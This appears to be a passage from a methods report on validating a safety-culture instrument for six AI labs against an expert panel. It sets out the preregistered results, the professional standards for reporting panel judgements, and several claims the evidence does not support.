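In March 2027 the team compared a five-item culture instrument with outside judgements of six labs. It had published its plan on 11 January, before questioning a panel of twelve people with inside knowledge of the labs, and did not change the plan afterwards. The instrument failed the planned test because it agreed less closely with the panel (ρ = 0.60) than with a measure of how much each lab publishes (0.83). Across six planned versions of the analysis, agreement with the panel ranged from 0.37 to 0.83, and the instrument passed in one. One lab had one undisclosed item, which the team scored at 50, 0 and 100. The instrument's agreement with the public rating was 0.94, but items worth 80 percent of its weight shared evidence with that rating. When the team removed the shared evidence from the rating, agreement fell to 0.54. In a separate planned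 test, the staff survey alone correlated at 0.94 with the panel and at 0.09 with how much each lab publishes. The team recommends testing the survey further and advises against using the full instrument to rank labs.

The scores should appear in a table beside the paragraph, along with a description of the panel. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME), the main professional standards for tests in the United States, calls for reporting the experts' qualifications and training, how far they agreed and whether they worked independently. Experts no longer count as independent once they have discussed their answers, so if the panel used the IDEA protocol, the evaluator should calculate agreement from the answers members gave before the discussion.

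The results above would not justify any of these claims:

- "The instrument is valid." AERA, APA and NCME reject unqualified statements of this kind, because evidence supports a particular use of a score. A survey might be good enough for deciding which lab to investigate but not for advising investors.
- "The instrument doesn't measure safety culture." Failing a test doesn't prove the opposite. Schubert and colleagues advise researchers who want to claim that an effect is negligible to show that it lies within a range too small to matter, and a correlation of 0.60 plainly doesn't.
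- "Independent raters confirm our scores." The raters read much of the same evidence.
- "Lab R has a better safety culture than Lab P." The survey puts R ahead, but the order in the panel's answers depends on how the evaluator weights them.
- "Safety culture at Lab U is getting worse." The evaluator has measured it only once.
- "Labs with higher scores are less likely to cause a catastrophe." Nobody has tested this, and the hospital study found no link between culture scores and deaths even with 164 hospitals to compare.
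- "The true agreement with the panel is 0.80." If the instrument's reliability is 0.8 and the panel's is 0.7, correcting for noise does raise 0.60 to 0.80. But the professional standards require the uncorrected figure and the method beside it, and the same correction would raise the correlation with openness too.
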